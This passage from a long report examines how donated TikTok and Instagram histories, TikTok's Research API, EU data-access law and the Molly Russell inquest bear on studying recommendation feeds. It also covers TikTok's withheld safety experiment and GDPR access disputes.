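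Similar suspicions arose in France. A *Le Monde* article from 6 November, listed on the French researchers' website, described users who believed that platforms were censoring the protests, including by deleting videos. Censorship could explain the 34% drop in views for small creators who showed violence, but so could rules against graphic content or viewers swiping away. The public counts can't separate these explanations.

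## Checking TikTok's researcher interface against users' histories

Researchers who receive a donated TikTok history have to look up what the videos in it were. Of the twelve donation projects that Hase and colleagues reviewed, five reported that exports lacked some information about content, including all four that had collected TikTok data. TikTok's official source for these details is its Research API, which lets approved researchers request a video's description, creator and other public information. TikTok opened it to European researchers in July 2023. In 2025, Entrena-Serrano and colleagues tested it for AI Forensics, an organisation that investigates algorithms. They found that about one in eight videos in a set of donated histories was still public on TikTok but unavailable through the API.

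Donated histories are well suited to this test because the researcher already knows which videos to expect. A researcher who asks the API for every video with a certain hashtag can't tell from the answer whether any are missing. Each link in a donated history can be tested separately, so the history doesn't have to be complete.

### Requesting 260,000 videos

Entrena-Serrano and colleagues started with about 260,000 links and requested them in batches of 100, the largest size the API allowed. The API returned nothing for 70,239 of them (27%), and the researchers couldn't tell why from its error messages. They therefore scraped TikTok's website, using a program to visit each link and check whether the video was still there. About 36% of the missing videos were deleted, private or visible only to friends. The rest, around 44,000, were public.

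Some of these were missing because of a fault in the API, which sometimes left out public videos when a batch also included videos that were no longer public. Requesting the public videos again in new batches recovered about 12,000.

The researchers then began requesting the remaining 32,000 videos one at a time, trying each on two consecutive days. The API allowed only 1,000 requests a day, so the whole list would have taken about 64 days. They stopped on 16 May 2025 to write their report. By then they had confirmed that 18,961 videos were unavailable and had recovered only a few hundred more, so finishing the list would probably have changed the result very little.

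| The 70,239 videos missing at first | Share | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieved after repeated requests | 18% | 12,400 |
| No longer public | 36% | 25,300 |
| Public but unavailable through the API | 46% | 32,300 |

The figure of one in eight comes from dividing the last group by the whole set:

32,300 / 260,000 ≈ 12.4%

The whole set includes the 25,300 videos that were no longer public. The API failed to return 13.8% of the videos that were still public. A donation study that relied on the API would lose both groups, leaving it with no description for about 22% of its videos after all the repeated requests, or 27% after only one request.

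The researchers also checked whether the problem was limited to the donated links. Each day for a week in May 2025, they collected the first 100 videos that TikTok's German For You feed showed to a logged-out user. They then requested ten random videos from each of 339 creators, leaving out Canadian accounts and videos less than three days old. The API returned all ten videos for 69% of the creators and none for five, including the British newspaper The Sun, which had 30 million followers.

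### Which gaps TikTok had documented

| Missing from the API | In TikTok's documentation? | What the researchers found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos by creators under 18 | Yes | Some of the unexplained videos may belong here |
| Videos from Canada | Yes | About as many as the advertisements |
| Very new videos | Yes, for up to 48 hours | Many still missing for up to 72 hours |
| Advertisements | No | Almost 10,000 |
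| TikTok's own videos | No | 32 |
| Other whole accounts | No | 73 accounts |

TikTok's list of fields excluded Canadian videos from the API, but its introductory page confusingly used them as an example. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues learned of the exclusion only during the test, when they found 163 accounts that each had at least five videos in the donated histories and none in the API. Canada was the listed region for 90 of these accounts. Several of the other 73 also belonged to Canadians, so TikTok may use something other than the public region to decide where an account belongs.

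Many of the advertisements appeared under a name that the advertiser had made up or TikTok had randomly generated. An advertisement for the mobile game Evony, for instance, used the game's name even though another account already had it. The video was public and had its own ID, but the API returned nothing for it. TikTok lists advertisements aimed at EU users in a separate public library, which researchers have criticised as hard to use and incomplete.

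TikTok's own videos were rare but could have very large audiences. One of the 32, chief executive Shou Zi Chew's response to the US bill to ban the app, had more than 30 million views. Researchers using the interface to study TikTok's campaign against the ban would have missed this video.

About 21% of the 70,239 videos were unavailable for no reason the researchers could identify. They sent TikTok examples, shared the report before publication and agreed to meet the API team. When they published it in June 2025, TikTok had not explained the gaps publicly. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers* describes bug reports that went unanswered, although TikTok's documentation asks researchers to report such errors.

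These figures describe the API in spring 2025. The share of missing videos will also vary between groups of donors. That share would presumably be much higher in Canada, where people are likely to watch more Canadian creators.

### How missing advertisements can reverse a result

Leaving out advertisements can bias a study, because companies choose whom to show them to.

Suppose researchers want to know whether young women or young men see more videos about weight loss. Suppose also that each group's histories contain 1,000 videos, 40 of them advertisements, and that the API returns everything except the advertisements.

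| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary videos about weight loss | 20 | 30 |
| Advertisements about weight loss | 30 | 5 |
| True share of all videos | 50/1,000 = 5.0% | 35/1,000 = 3.5% |
| Share calculated from the API | 20/960 = 2.1% | 30/960 = 3.1% |

Women saw more of these videos, but the study would report that men did. Collecting more histories wouldn't help, because the same kind of video would be missing from each.

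Researchers who study only TikTok's recommendations may want to leave out advertisements, but the export doesn't label them. Only about 30% of the public videos missing in the AI Forensics test were advertisements, so leaving out every public video that the API can't find would also exclude videos by Canadian creators and The Sun. A better solution is to scrape the details of whatever the API doesn't return, and to report how many videos came from each source. TikTok's terms don't allow scraping, although *WhichTok?* notes that US courts have repeatedly protected the scraping of public data.

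### Searching for videos with three different tools

Looking up known links is the easiest way to check the API. Many studies instead search for videos on a subject, which makes missing videos much harder to detect. In August 2025, *WhichTok?* ran the same searches with the Research API and two scraping tools, the free program Pyktok and the commercial service Apify. Pyktok's hashtag and keyword searches weren't working, so only the Research API and Apify could be compared on those.

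For hashtags, the API returned about 442,000 videos and Apify about 10,000. No video appeared in both sets, and the same was true of the keyword results. Apify's videos had far more views, likes, shares and comments.

Much of the lack of overlap follows from how the tools work. The API returned the newest videos first, and for the very common keyword "fyp", it reached its limit or stopped after covering just six minutes of uploads. Apify copied what TikTok's website displayed to a visitor, and its results for the same keyword spanned at least five years. Two small samples from billions of videos would rarely overlap even if both tools worked perfectly.

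The results for individual accounts are harder to explain. The researchers used each tool to request the 50 most recent videos from four well-known accounts, including those of Donald Trump and Netflix. The two scrapers largely agreed, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.71, but the API's results overlapped with theirs only for Trump's account. For the other three accounts, the videos that both scrapers found were all posted within six days, so the API's delay of two or three days could explain part of the difference.

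The API also has a setting that is supposed to return videos in random order. With this setting on, the API stopped after the first page of results and returned only about a tenth of the videos requested, which the documentation didn't mention. Without a complete list of TikTok's videos, nobody outside the company can check whether the sample was random.

These differences affect donation studies that compare histories with a list of public videos, as the French protest researchers plan to do. Suppose a team builds a list of vaccine videos and counts how many appear in each donor's history. A list of popular videos from Apify would probably produce many more matches than an equally long list of little-watched ones from the API, so the donors would appear to have seen more vaccine videos. *WhichTok?* advises against simply combining data from different tools. It suggests testing whether the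 tool changes the result, and trusting findings more if they hold regardless of the tool.

### Public and internal data under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires TikTok to help researchers. The DSA regulates online services and places extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from a platform.

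The first, in Article 40(12), covers public data. Researchers apply directly to the company. The European Commission (2025) explains that they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data. They can request only what they need to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or the spread of illegal content. The Research API is one of TikTok's tools for providing this access.

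Researchers outside universities have to use a more restrictive tool, the Virtual Compute Environment. They run their analysis inside TikTok's system, where the company can monitor it, and TikTok employees check larger queries before releasing the results. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking TikTok's Data Access Illusion* reports that the campaign group Democracy Reporting International got one login for its whole team and later appeared to lose it without explanation.

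The second route, in Article 40(4), can also cover internal data. The Weizenbaum Institute gives personalised recommendation histories and internal documents as examples, along with public data that a platform fails to provide. In principle, researchers could use this route to find out which videos were advertisements or which feed a video came from. They could also ask for the results of experiments that platforms run on their users.

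For this route, a national regulator vets the researchers and decides on the request. This is usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, because most of the large platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but the European Commission's detailed rules don't require these to be complete, and researchers can ask for data that isn't listed.

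### The Commission's findings against TikTok and Meta

On 24 October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It suspected them of using burdensome procedures and tools that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data (SCL, *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). This fits what AI Forensics had found at TikTok. Meta denied breaking the law (RTÉ, *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*).

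The European Commission's complaint about researchers' access is only a preliminary finding. Its *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* reports that it made some commitments from Meta legally binding on 30 November 2026. These cover how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, and don't settle the complaint about access. The Commission has gone further against X, which received the first fine under the DSA.

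### No approvals by mid-September 2026

Vetted access to internal data started in late October 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No researcher had obtained any data by then, a Commission official said in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine* (Bruns, 2026) reports, from a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, that regulators had still not approved any applications by 16 September. It also describes the companies' data catalogues as highly superficial so far.

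One of the first applications came from a team studying paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) explain in *If at first you don't succeed* that they asked for public posts they couldn't get because of faults in the API, and for internal data such as reported content and moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven requirements.

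The regulator's substantial objections were that the team had neither shown that its data security was adequate nor properly justified the data and time periods it wanted. Another reason was a formality. The researchers were employed by two Dutch universities but failed to prove their status, as their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame because they had prepared the application like a request for research funding, when it was a legal procedure that needed help from their universities' lawyers and security staff.

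Donated histories could help with part of such an application. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, researchers must first assess whether public access would meet their needs. A list of videos that donors watched and that are still on TikTok's website, but that the API can't find, would be good evidence that public access isn't enough.

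## Histories as evidence after a death: the Molly Russell inquest and later cases

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow in north-west London, died in November 2017. An inquest, in which a coroner establishes how someone died without ruling on legal liability, ended in September 2022. Records of what Molly had liked, saved and shared online were central to the evidence. In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2022), the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content".

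### What the records contained

Walker's report contains no counts of posts, but The Independent's *Molly Russell* summarises court evidence that does. In her last six months, Molly liked, saved or shared 16,300 Instagram posts, and 2,100 of them (13%) related to depression, self-harm or suicide. The court also heard of 11,000 likes, 5,000 saves and 3,500 shares. These total 19,500, so she must have engaged with some posts in more than one way. An often-repeated average of 130 engagements a day would be nearly 24,000 over six months, so it probably includes other kinds of activity.

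The 13% is a share of the posts Molly reacted to, and the share among all the posts Instagram showed her could have been higher or lower. Suppose a user sees 50,000 ordinary posts and likes 10% of them, and sees 2,500 sad posts and likes 40% of those. Sad posts would make up 17% of the user's likes but only 5% of the posts seen. If the user had looked at sad posts for a long time but rarely liked them, the likes would have understated their share instead.

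Pinterest, where users save images called pins to themed boards, supplied a fuller record. The family's solicitor, Merry Varney, writes in *A family’s battle against the tech giants* (2022) that the record showed each pin, the time, and whether Molly had saved it, enlarged it or only paused on it. Because it included pauses, it came much closer than a list of likes to showing what she had seen. Jersey Evening Post's *Five-year wait ends for Molly Russell’s family as inquest set to begin* (2022) reports more than 15,000 engagements on Pinterest in the same six months, including 3,000 saves.

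There was also some direct evidence of recommendations. Pinterest had emailed Molly suggestions for pins about depression, which shows that the company had linked her account to the subject. According to police evidence reported by Campaign Asia, Instagram's algorithm had recommended 476 accounts to her, 34 of them (7%) with sad or depressive content, though one account can supply hundreds of posts or none. The published figures don't show how many of the 2,100 posts came from recommendations and how many from accounts Molly already followed or had searched for.

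### Nearly five years to obtain the records

According to Varney, Pinterest provided its records promptly and all at once. Meta, which owns Instagram, first sent the family Molly's likes, saves and shares in late September 2020, the night before a hearing. The family asked for more within a few weeks, but by February 2021 Meta was still unwilling to discuss it. LBC's *‘Concern’ over some social media material Molly Russell accessed before she died* reports that the family's barrister also complained of "enormous" spreadsheets with redactions and links to private or deactivated profiles. Researchers who work with donated histories also encounter dead links, but they can usually leave out the missing posts, while an inquest into one person's death has no other histories to use.

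On 18 February 2022, Walker ordered Meta to disclose what its algorithms had shown Molly or how they had chosen what to promote to her. He also ordered it to hand over posts from private accounts that she had liked or saved. Leigh Day's *Molly Russell's family deeply disappointed by inquest adjournment* (2022), from Varney's law firm, says that Meta had argued that data protection prevented this, but then provided the equivalent of 36,000 pages of redacted material. The family's lawyers couldn't read it all before the planned April hearing, and Walker postponed the inquest.

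On 23 August, less than a month before the inquest's new date, Meta supplied over 1,200 more posts that Molly had engaged with. She had died four years and nine months earlier. These accounts of the delay come from the family's lawyers, but the dates are specific and the postponement is on record. Varney says the family still doesn't know everything Molly saw on Instagram.

### How the coroner reasoned

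Walker's report covers the nature of the material, how it reached Molly and her state of health. He found that the algorithms had sometimes led to "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which the platforms had selected without her asking. A finding like this depends on timestamps, because the 2,100 Instagram posts would average 11 or 12 a day whether they came steadily or a hundred at a time.

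He then reasoned that binge periods were likely to have harmed her if they involved this kind of content. She was already ill and vulnerable because of her age, so he found it likely that the material had worsened her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". In a coroner's court, "likely" means more probable than not. "More than minimal" sets only a lower limit, so the contribution could have been modest or very large.

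The records could not have supplied that last step, for which the court had evidence from Navin Venugopal, a child psychiatrist who had viewed the material. *Molly's Inquest*, a day-by-day account by the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity her family founded, reports his opinion that the material would "certainly" have affected her and made her feel more hopeless. He could no longer examine Molly, but the records made his clinical judgement better informed than it could otherwise have been. Her family told the inquest that she had seemed brighter in her last couple of months, and her school had not known the extent of what she could see.

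Depression can also lead someone to look for posts about depression, so the 2,100 posts may have been partly a symptom. Walker's conclusion is consistent with this, since he did not find that the posts had started her illness. Measuring how much they contributed would require knowing how Molly would have fared with a different feed. Nobody could even compare her feed with an earlier, unranked one, because Instagram began ranking posts by algorithm in 2016, around the time she joined. Evidence about groups, such as the link between heavy TikTok use and addiction scores, can't show what happened to one person either.

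### The companies' response

Pinterest's head of community operations, Judson Hoffman, told the inquest that the site had not been safe when Molly used it and that he deeply regretted what she had seen there. Meta's head of health and wellbeing, Elizabeth Lagone, defended most of the Instagram posts, saying that it was safe for people to express themselves and that the posts were often a cry for help. She conceded that two posts shown in court had broken Instagram's rules, and apologised that Molly had seen them, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022).

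In its formal reply to the coroner in December 2022, *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022), Meta defended ranking by saying that it is almost universal online because there is too much content for people to sort through. Meta added that Instagram applies stricter standards to posts it recommends than to posts it allows, and that it had begun prompting teenagers to change topic if they dwelt on one for too long.

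Walker had also expressed concern that parents could not see what their children were viewing. Meta replied that if a parent and teenager both agreed to supervision, the parent could see whom the teenager followed and how long the teenager spent on Instagram. The tools it listed did not include a record of the posts the teenager had viewed. Meta cited official British guidance that constant monitoring can weaken a child's sense of having a private space. This is a reasonable argument against giving a living teenager's history to a parent, but it applies much less to a coroner investigating a death.

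### Access to a dead child's data

The GDPR and the British version of it protect only living people, so a parent can't use a dead child's right of access. A parent who knows the password may still be able to request an export, but any delay could mean losing data. Instagram's watch histories went back two weeks at most in late 2024, so an export requested three weeks after a death would probably contain no watch history.

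Walker recommended that the government consider access to the material children view and how long platforms keep it. Section 101 of the Online Safety Act 2023 gave coroners a way to get such records through Ofcom, the British communications regulator. As the law firm Bevan Brittan's *Coronial investigative powers* explains, Ofcom can require a platform to disclose:

- the content a child encountered
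- how the child came to encounter it
- how the child interacted with it
- what the child had posted.

The second item is the most valuable addition, because a watch history doesn't show whether the child searched for a video or the algorithm supplied it. Ofcom's demands must be proportionate, so a coroner can't assume a platform will have to hand over everything it holds.

The power is of little use if the platform has already deleted the data. In February 2025, four British families sued TikTok in the US state of Delaware over their children's deaths, and said they wanted to see the children's account data. A TikTok manager, Giles Derrington, told the BBC that the company no longer had some of it because of legal requirements to remove data. Data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. This protects most users, but a parent may not know to ask for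 the data until the company has deleted it. If the missing data included a child's watch history, a court may never establish what TikTok showed that child.

Section 124 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 30 September 2025, is meant to prevent such losses. According to Ofcom's *Statement* (2025), the regulator must order platforms to preserve a child's data if a coroner investigating the child's death gives it certain information. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted statement on consultation on data preservation notices* lists content, metadata, search requests, friend lists and channels followed among the data platforms must keep. An order can't recover data deleted before it arrives, so evidence may be lost if the coroner is slow to contact Ofcom.

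Preserving data doesn't give parents a copy of it. Ofcom has also drafted guidance on how platforms should treat bereaved parents, which includes giving them a named team or person to handle their concerns and a clear time limit for replies. It asked for comments on the draft by 23 March 2026.

### The safety feature TikTok withheld

A confidential document from 2023 shows that TikTok had withheld safety changes from a tenth of its American users. TikTok handed it over in litigation against social media companies, and the court sealed it, but Bloomberg Businessweek published an investigation of it by Olivia Carville on 4 August 2026. Carville describes its contents in a later article, *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (2026).

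The changes were meant to break up runs of potentially harmful videos, but about 15 million users did not receive them. One of these users was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from Bayport, New York. TikTok randomly assigned his account to this group on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide within a month. The document states that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design". It describes withholding them as a balance between safety and measuring the effect on daily active users and other core metrics.

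Two senators, Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), wrote to TikTok on 19 August with 13 questions. Their letter draws on Carville's reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation. They add that TikTok announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos, but did not disclose that it was withholding the protection from a control group. They also cite TikTok's own review of the 7,563 videos Chase watched in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. According to the review, 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and nearly 10% broke TikTok's rules.

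An export would have let his family reconstruct only part of this:

| | Exported watch history | TikTok's internal review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos watched | Links and times | 7,563 videos in two weeks |
| What they were about | Only if the links still work | Themes assessed by TikTok |
| Whether they broke the rules | Not recorded | Nearly 10% did |
| Experiment the account was in | Not recorded | Group and date of assignment |

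Researchers could have classified many of the videos themselves, though not those TikTok had since deleted. They could not have worked out which group Chase was in, because none of the fields that researchers have described in TikTok's exports records an experiment, and a long run of sad videos can also appear in the history of someone who had the protection.

### What the experiment can show

TikTok told Carville that it was deeply committed to users' safety, especially teenagers', and continued to invest in detecting and removing harmful content. In October 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, added the experiment to an existing lawsuit against the company. Carville and Mekelburg (2026) report in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* that TikTok responded in a court filing, confirming that in some tests a portion of its traffic "continued to receive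 the original experience" but denying that this made TikTok less safe for those users.

Much of this disagreement depends on what the control group is compared with. Users in that group were no worse off than before TikTok introduced the feature, but they lacked a protection that other users had. Companies need a comparison group to find out whether a safety feature works, and the senators accept that such testing is common. They object that TikTok included minors and seemed preoccupied with the effect on engagement. TikTok could have tested the feature on adults only, although the results might not have applied to teenagers.

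Random assignment would let TikTok estimate how much the feature changed feeds on average. The senators asked for those results, but neither their letter nor Carville's articles include them. If the feature had little effect, being in the control group would have made little difference to what Chase saw. Even a large average effect would not show what his feed would have contained with the feature on, or whether he would have lived.

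Hidden experiments also affect research on donated histories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sad videos make up 2% of the feed for people with a protection and 6% for people without it. Among 100 American donors, about ten would lack the protection and see three times as many sad videos as the rest. A researcher with only the donors' exports would probably attribute the difference to those ten people's tastes. An experiment could also make a topic persist in some feeds, as mental health videos seemed to in The Washington Post's study.

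This may already have happened in the dataset of 347 TikTok users. Their histories ran until February 2022, after TikTok had begun the experiment, and about a third of them lived in North or Central America. If most of that third were in the United States, around ten were probably in the group without the protection.

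## Legal disputes over what the copy must contain

TikTok's exports don't show which experiments an account was in, how the algorithm scored a video or how long the user watched it. If TikTok stores this information about a user, it is very likely personal data, and the GDPR entitles the user to a copy. But companies choose what goes into their download tools, and a user who wants more has to complain to a regulator or go to court. A decision on one complaint about YouTube took more than six and a half years. The EU is considering whether to let companies refuse more requests.

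### What the GDPR requires

The relevant duties are in Articles 12, 15 and 20, and each could add something to the study of recommendations.

| What the user should get | Article | What it could add to a study of recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of the data | 15(3) | Watch times, the feed each video came from and experiment groups, if the company stores them |
| The purposes | 15(1)(a) | Whether the company uses watch time for recommendations, advertising or both |
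| The recipients | 15(1)(c) | Which other companies receive the history |
| How long the company keeps the data | 15(1)(d) | Why some TikTok histories covered 180 days and others 455 |
| The source of data that didn't come from the user | 15(1)(g) | Whether activity in other apps could affect the feed |
| The logic behind certain automated decisions | 15(1)(h) | Which behaviour changed the ranking |
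| An intelligible answer | 12(1) | Donors could see what they were handing over |
| A machine-readable file | 20 | Researchers could analyse thousands of entries |

Hase and colleagues point out that a company can't meet these duties by referring users to its privacy policy, because the answer has to be about the person who asked. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in 2023 that companies may also have to add context if people need it to understand their data. A TikTok watch history arguably doesn't meet this requirement, since nobody can tell from a numbered link what they watched.

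Article 20 covers only data that the user has "provided". Regulators count observed behaviour, such as a watch history, as provided data, but not the conclusions a company draws from it. TikTok's list of a user's inferred interests therefore falls only under Article 15, which doesn't guarantee a machine-readable file.

Users also can't get data that the company no longer has. If TikTok's system calculates a score and deletes it a second later, the copy can't include it. Users can't easily check whether this has happened. Researchers in all twelve of the donation projects that Hase and colleagues reviewed were unsure whether their exports were complete, mostly because the platforms hadn't published what data they collected.

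### noyb's complaint against TikTok

In December 2025, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed two complaints with the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a TikTok user. He had asked TikTok for his data, and the company had referred him to its download tool. According to noyb's *TikTok unlawfully tracks your shopping habits* (2025), TikTok later admitted that the tool contained only the data it considered most "relevant".

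After repeated inquiries, TikTok told him that it also had data about his use of other apps, including actions such as adding a product to a shopping cart. The data showed that he used Grindr, a gay dating app. noyb believes that Grindr passed this to TikTok through AppsFlyer, an Israeli tracking company. TikTok still didn't explain which data it was processing and for what purposes.

The first complaint is about this incomplete answer. In the second, which also names Grindr and AppsFlyer, noyb argues that the companies had no legal basis for sharing the data, especially because it could reveal his sexual orientation. noyb wants TikTok to supply the missing information and all three companies to stop the processing. It also suggests a fine.

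This is noyb's account, and neither complaint appears to have led to a public decision as of early December 2026. But if TikTok did describe its tool this way, an export can list every video someone watched, as it did in Karnam and colleagues' audit, and still omit much of the data TikTok holds.

The data from other apps could also matter to research on the feed. Suppose a man puts running shoes in a shopping app's cart and then starts getting marathon videos on TikTok. If his TikTok history contains no earlier running videos, researchers would probably class the new ones as exploration, even if TikTok had chosen them because of the shoes. noyb's account doesn't establish that TikTok uses such data for recommendations, so an answer from TikTok about what it uses the data for would be valuable.

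### The request to YouTube

The case against YouTube began similarly in October 2018, when an Austrian user asked for all the data the platform held about him, including cookies and advertising profiles. Google, which owns YouTube, directed him to its online tools and privacy policy. He downloaded eight files from Takeout, Google's export service, and noyb complained on his behalf in January 2019.

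The Austrian authority ruled in his favour on 7 August 2025, as PPC Land's *Austrian authority orders YouTube to honor data access request after 5-year case* (2025) describes in detail. Google had not told him why it processed his data, how long it kept the data or who received it, and had left out data from cookies and other tracking. The authority accepted that a download portal can be lawful, but not one that makes people go through several tools and then contact support for whatever is missing. It also rejected Google's argument that his request was too imprecise.

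The authority also objected to files in JSON or OPML, formats meant for software, because it found that an average user could not understand them. Donation studies need JSON, but a company can meet both needs by supplying one version for people to read and another for software.

noyb (2025) puts the length of the case at five and a half years, although more than six and a half passed between the complaint and the decision. It blames Google, which argued that the case belonged in Ireland. The group's own timeline, noyb's *C014 YouTube LLC (USA)*, suggests that the blame should be shared more widely. Austria sent the case to Ireland within two weeks, and noyb itself contested Ireland's role. In November 2021, the Irish regulator said it had paused the case at noyb's request. Austria took over again in December 2022 and needed another two years and eight months to decide.

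The authority confirmed the decision to the news agency AFP (Malay Mail, 2025). Google had four weeks to comply or appeal, but it is unclear whether it appealed.

Ireland has handled other complaints about YouTube more quickly, through settlements. Data Protection Commission (2023) describes one that began in Portugal, reached the Irish regulator in March 2023 and was settled by December. A settlement may well suit someone who just wants their data, but it doesn't establish what Google must give the next person who asks. In Data Protection Commission (2024), an Italian user whose channel YouTube had removed also described being sent to Takeout.

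The TikTok complaint could take a similar route, because TikTok has its European headquarters in Ireland. New EU rules will set deadlines for some steps in cross-border cases from April 2027, according to *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of Austria's Datenschutzbehörde. The YouTube user won almost seven years after making the request, and even a much faster case would probably be too slow for a study.

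### Explaining an automated decision

Neither Austrian complaint focuses on how a platform ranks videos. The ruling most relevant to that question came from a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. She asked how the agency had reached this result.

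The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

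The two invented videos from the first section show what such an explanation could look like for a feed. With a like weighted three times as heavily as a finished view, video A scored 0.56 and video B scored 0.60, so B ranked first. Suppose the user had liked five fewer baking videos, and this had lowered the estimated chance of her liking B from 10% to 8%. B would have scored 0.30 + 3 × 0.08 = 0.54, and A would have ranked first. TikTok could tell her that five fewer likes would have reversed the order, without giving her the formula.

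Researchers use cloned test accounts to answer this kind of question. An explanation from the platform would be better evidence in one respect, because it would be about the user's own account. But researchers would need a way to check it, since TikTok could give a simple, plausible explanation that didn't match what its system had done.

### Does the ruling apply to a feed?

The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions that are fully automated and that have legal effects or affect someone "similarly significantly". The first condition is easy to meet because no employee reviews each user's feed, so the disagreement is mainly about the second.

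A platform could argue that placing one video above another has no significant effect, because the user can swipe past it. By comparison, being refused a phone contract is a definite loss, even at €10 a month. The EU also regulates feeds separately, through the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. This might suggest that lawmakers intended to require only a general description.

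The case for including feeds depends on their cumulative effect. By TikTok's own assessment, most of the videos Chase Nasca watched in his last two weeks had themes such as sadness. It would be strange to judge that feed's significance one video at a time. Under European regulators' guidance, even targeted advertising can affect someone significantly, for example if it exploits a known vulnerability. The Digital Services Act applies alongside the GDPR, so the general description it requires doesn't replace a personal explanation.

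The argument is fairly strong for a vulnerable teenager whose feed is full of self-harm videos, and much weaker for Lena's sourdough feed. No EU court appears to have decided the question for an ordinary feed. A court that extended the duty to feeds would also have to decide what needs explaining. An account of why a topic had taken up much of the feed that month would be more useful than 300 explanations a day, which nobody would read.

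Platforms would also object that explanations could reveal trade secrets. With thousands of answers like the one about baking videos, a competitor could start to work out the weights, and spammers could learn how to get their videos recommended. In the credit case, the Court ruled that a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

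In October 2025, the Austrian authority ordered a credit agency to explain which personal data had gone into someone's score, what mathematical and statistical principles it had used, how important each item was and how the score might affect future contracts. The order was not yet final when the authority published its annual report. A similar explanation of a feed would show researchers how much likes, follows and watch time had counted for a particular user, a question that experiments with test accounts have not settled.

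If the duty to explain doesn't cover feeds, users still have the right to a copy of their data. They could ask TikTok for any record it holds of the interests it has inferred about them or the experiments it has included them in.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. Companies can already charge for a request for data, or refuse it, if it is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The proposal would let them do the same when people abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data".

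The Commission presents the package as a way to simplify the rules and reduce the burden on companies. Its examples of abuse include provoking a company into refusing a request in order to claim compensation, and offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. According to Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification GDPR and ePrivacy*, companies would still have to show that a request was excessive, but would need less evidence than they do now.

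A student who joins a donation study for €20 and out of curiosity is using her rights for a purpose other than protecting her data. That alone shouldn't make her request abusive, because the proposal treats abuse as a separate requirement, and the Commission's examples all involve bad faith. But a company that wanted to obstruct a study would have a new argument. The proposal's explanatory text also treats overly broad requests as excessive, and donation studies often ask people to request everything. Google made a similar argument in the YouTube case and lost.

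Routine exports would probably be affected least, since a company gains little by questioning people who press a download button. People who ask for what the download tool leaves out, as noyb's complainant did, are at greater risk. Their requests take up employees' time and are also the most likely to reveal something new.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) that the Commission did no proper impact assessment, and warns that weaker access rights would make it harder for people to find out how companies use their data and to challenge misuse. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes a European Trade Union Institute study which found that the package would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work, which is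 also a purpose other than data protection.

The Court of Justice has so far protected requests like these. In a 2023 case, a patient wanted a copy of his dental records so that he could take action against his dentist. The Court ruled that he was entitled to a free first copy and didn't have to give a reason. In September 2025, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court, considered the case of a man who had signed up for an optician's newsletter, requested his data soon afterwards and then claimed compensation. Szpunar thought that even a first request could be excessive if the company proved abusive intent, but that a history of many requests would not be enough on its own. If courts can already deal with people who seek refusals for profit, the Commission has less reason to change the rule. It could reply that a clear rule would help small companies more than a chance to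 win in court.

The proposal is not yet law. A group of member states led by Germany and Poland blocked a compromise in June 2026, partly, according to EDRi, because some governments thought it didn't loosen the rules enough. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), although Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Most public discussion of that position has been about cookies and training AI on personal data.

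The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and the two sides then have to negotiate a final text. The Austrian authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, predicted in its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03* (2025) that the talks would take at least two or three years. The existing rules on access requests apply until the talks end.

### Exports that would serve research

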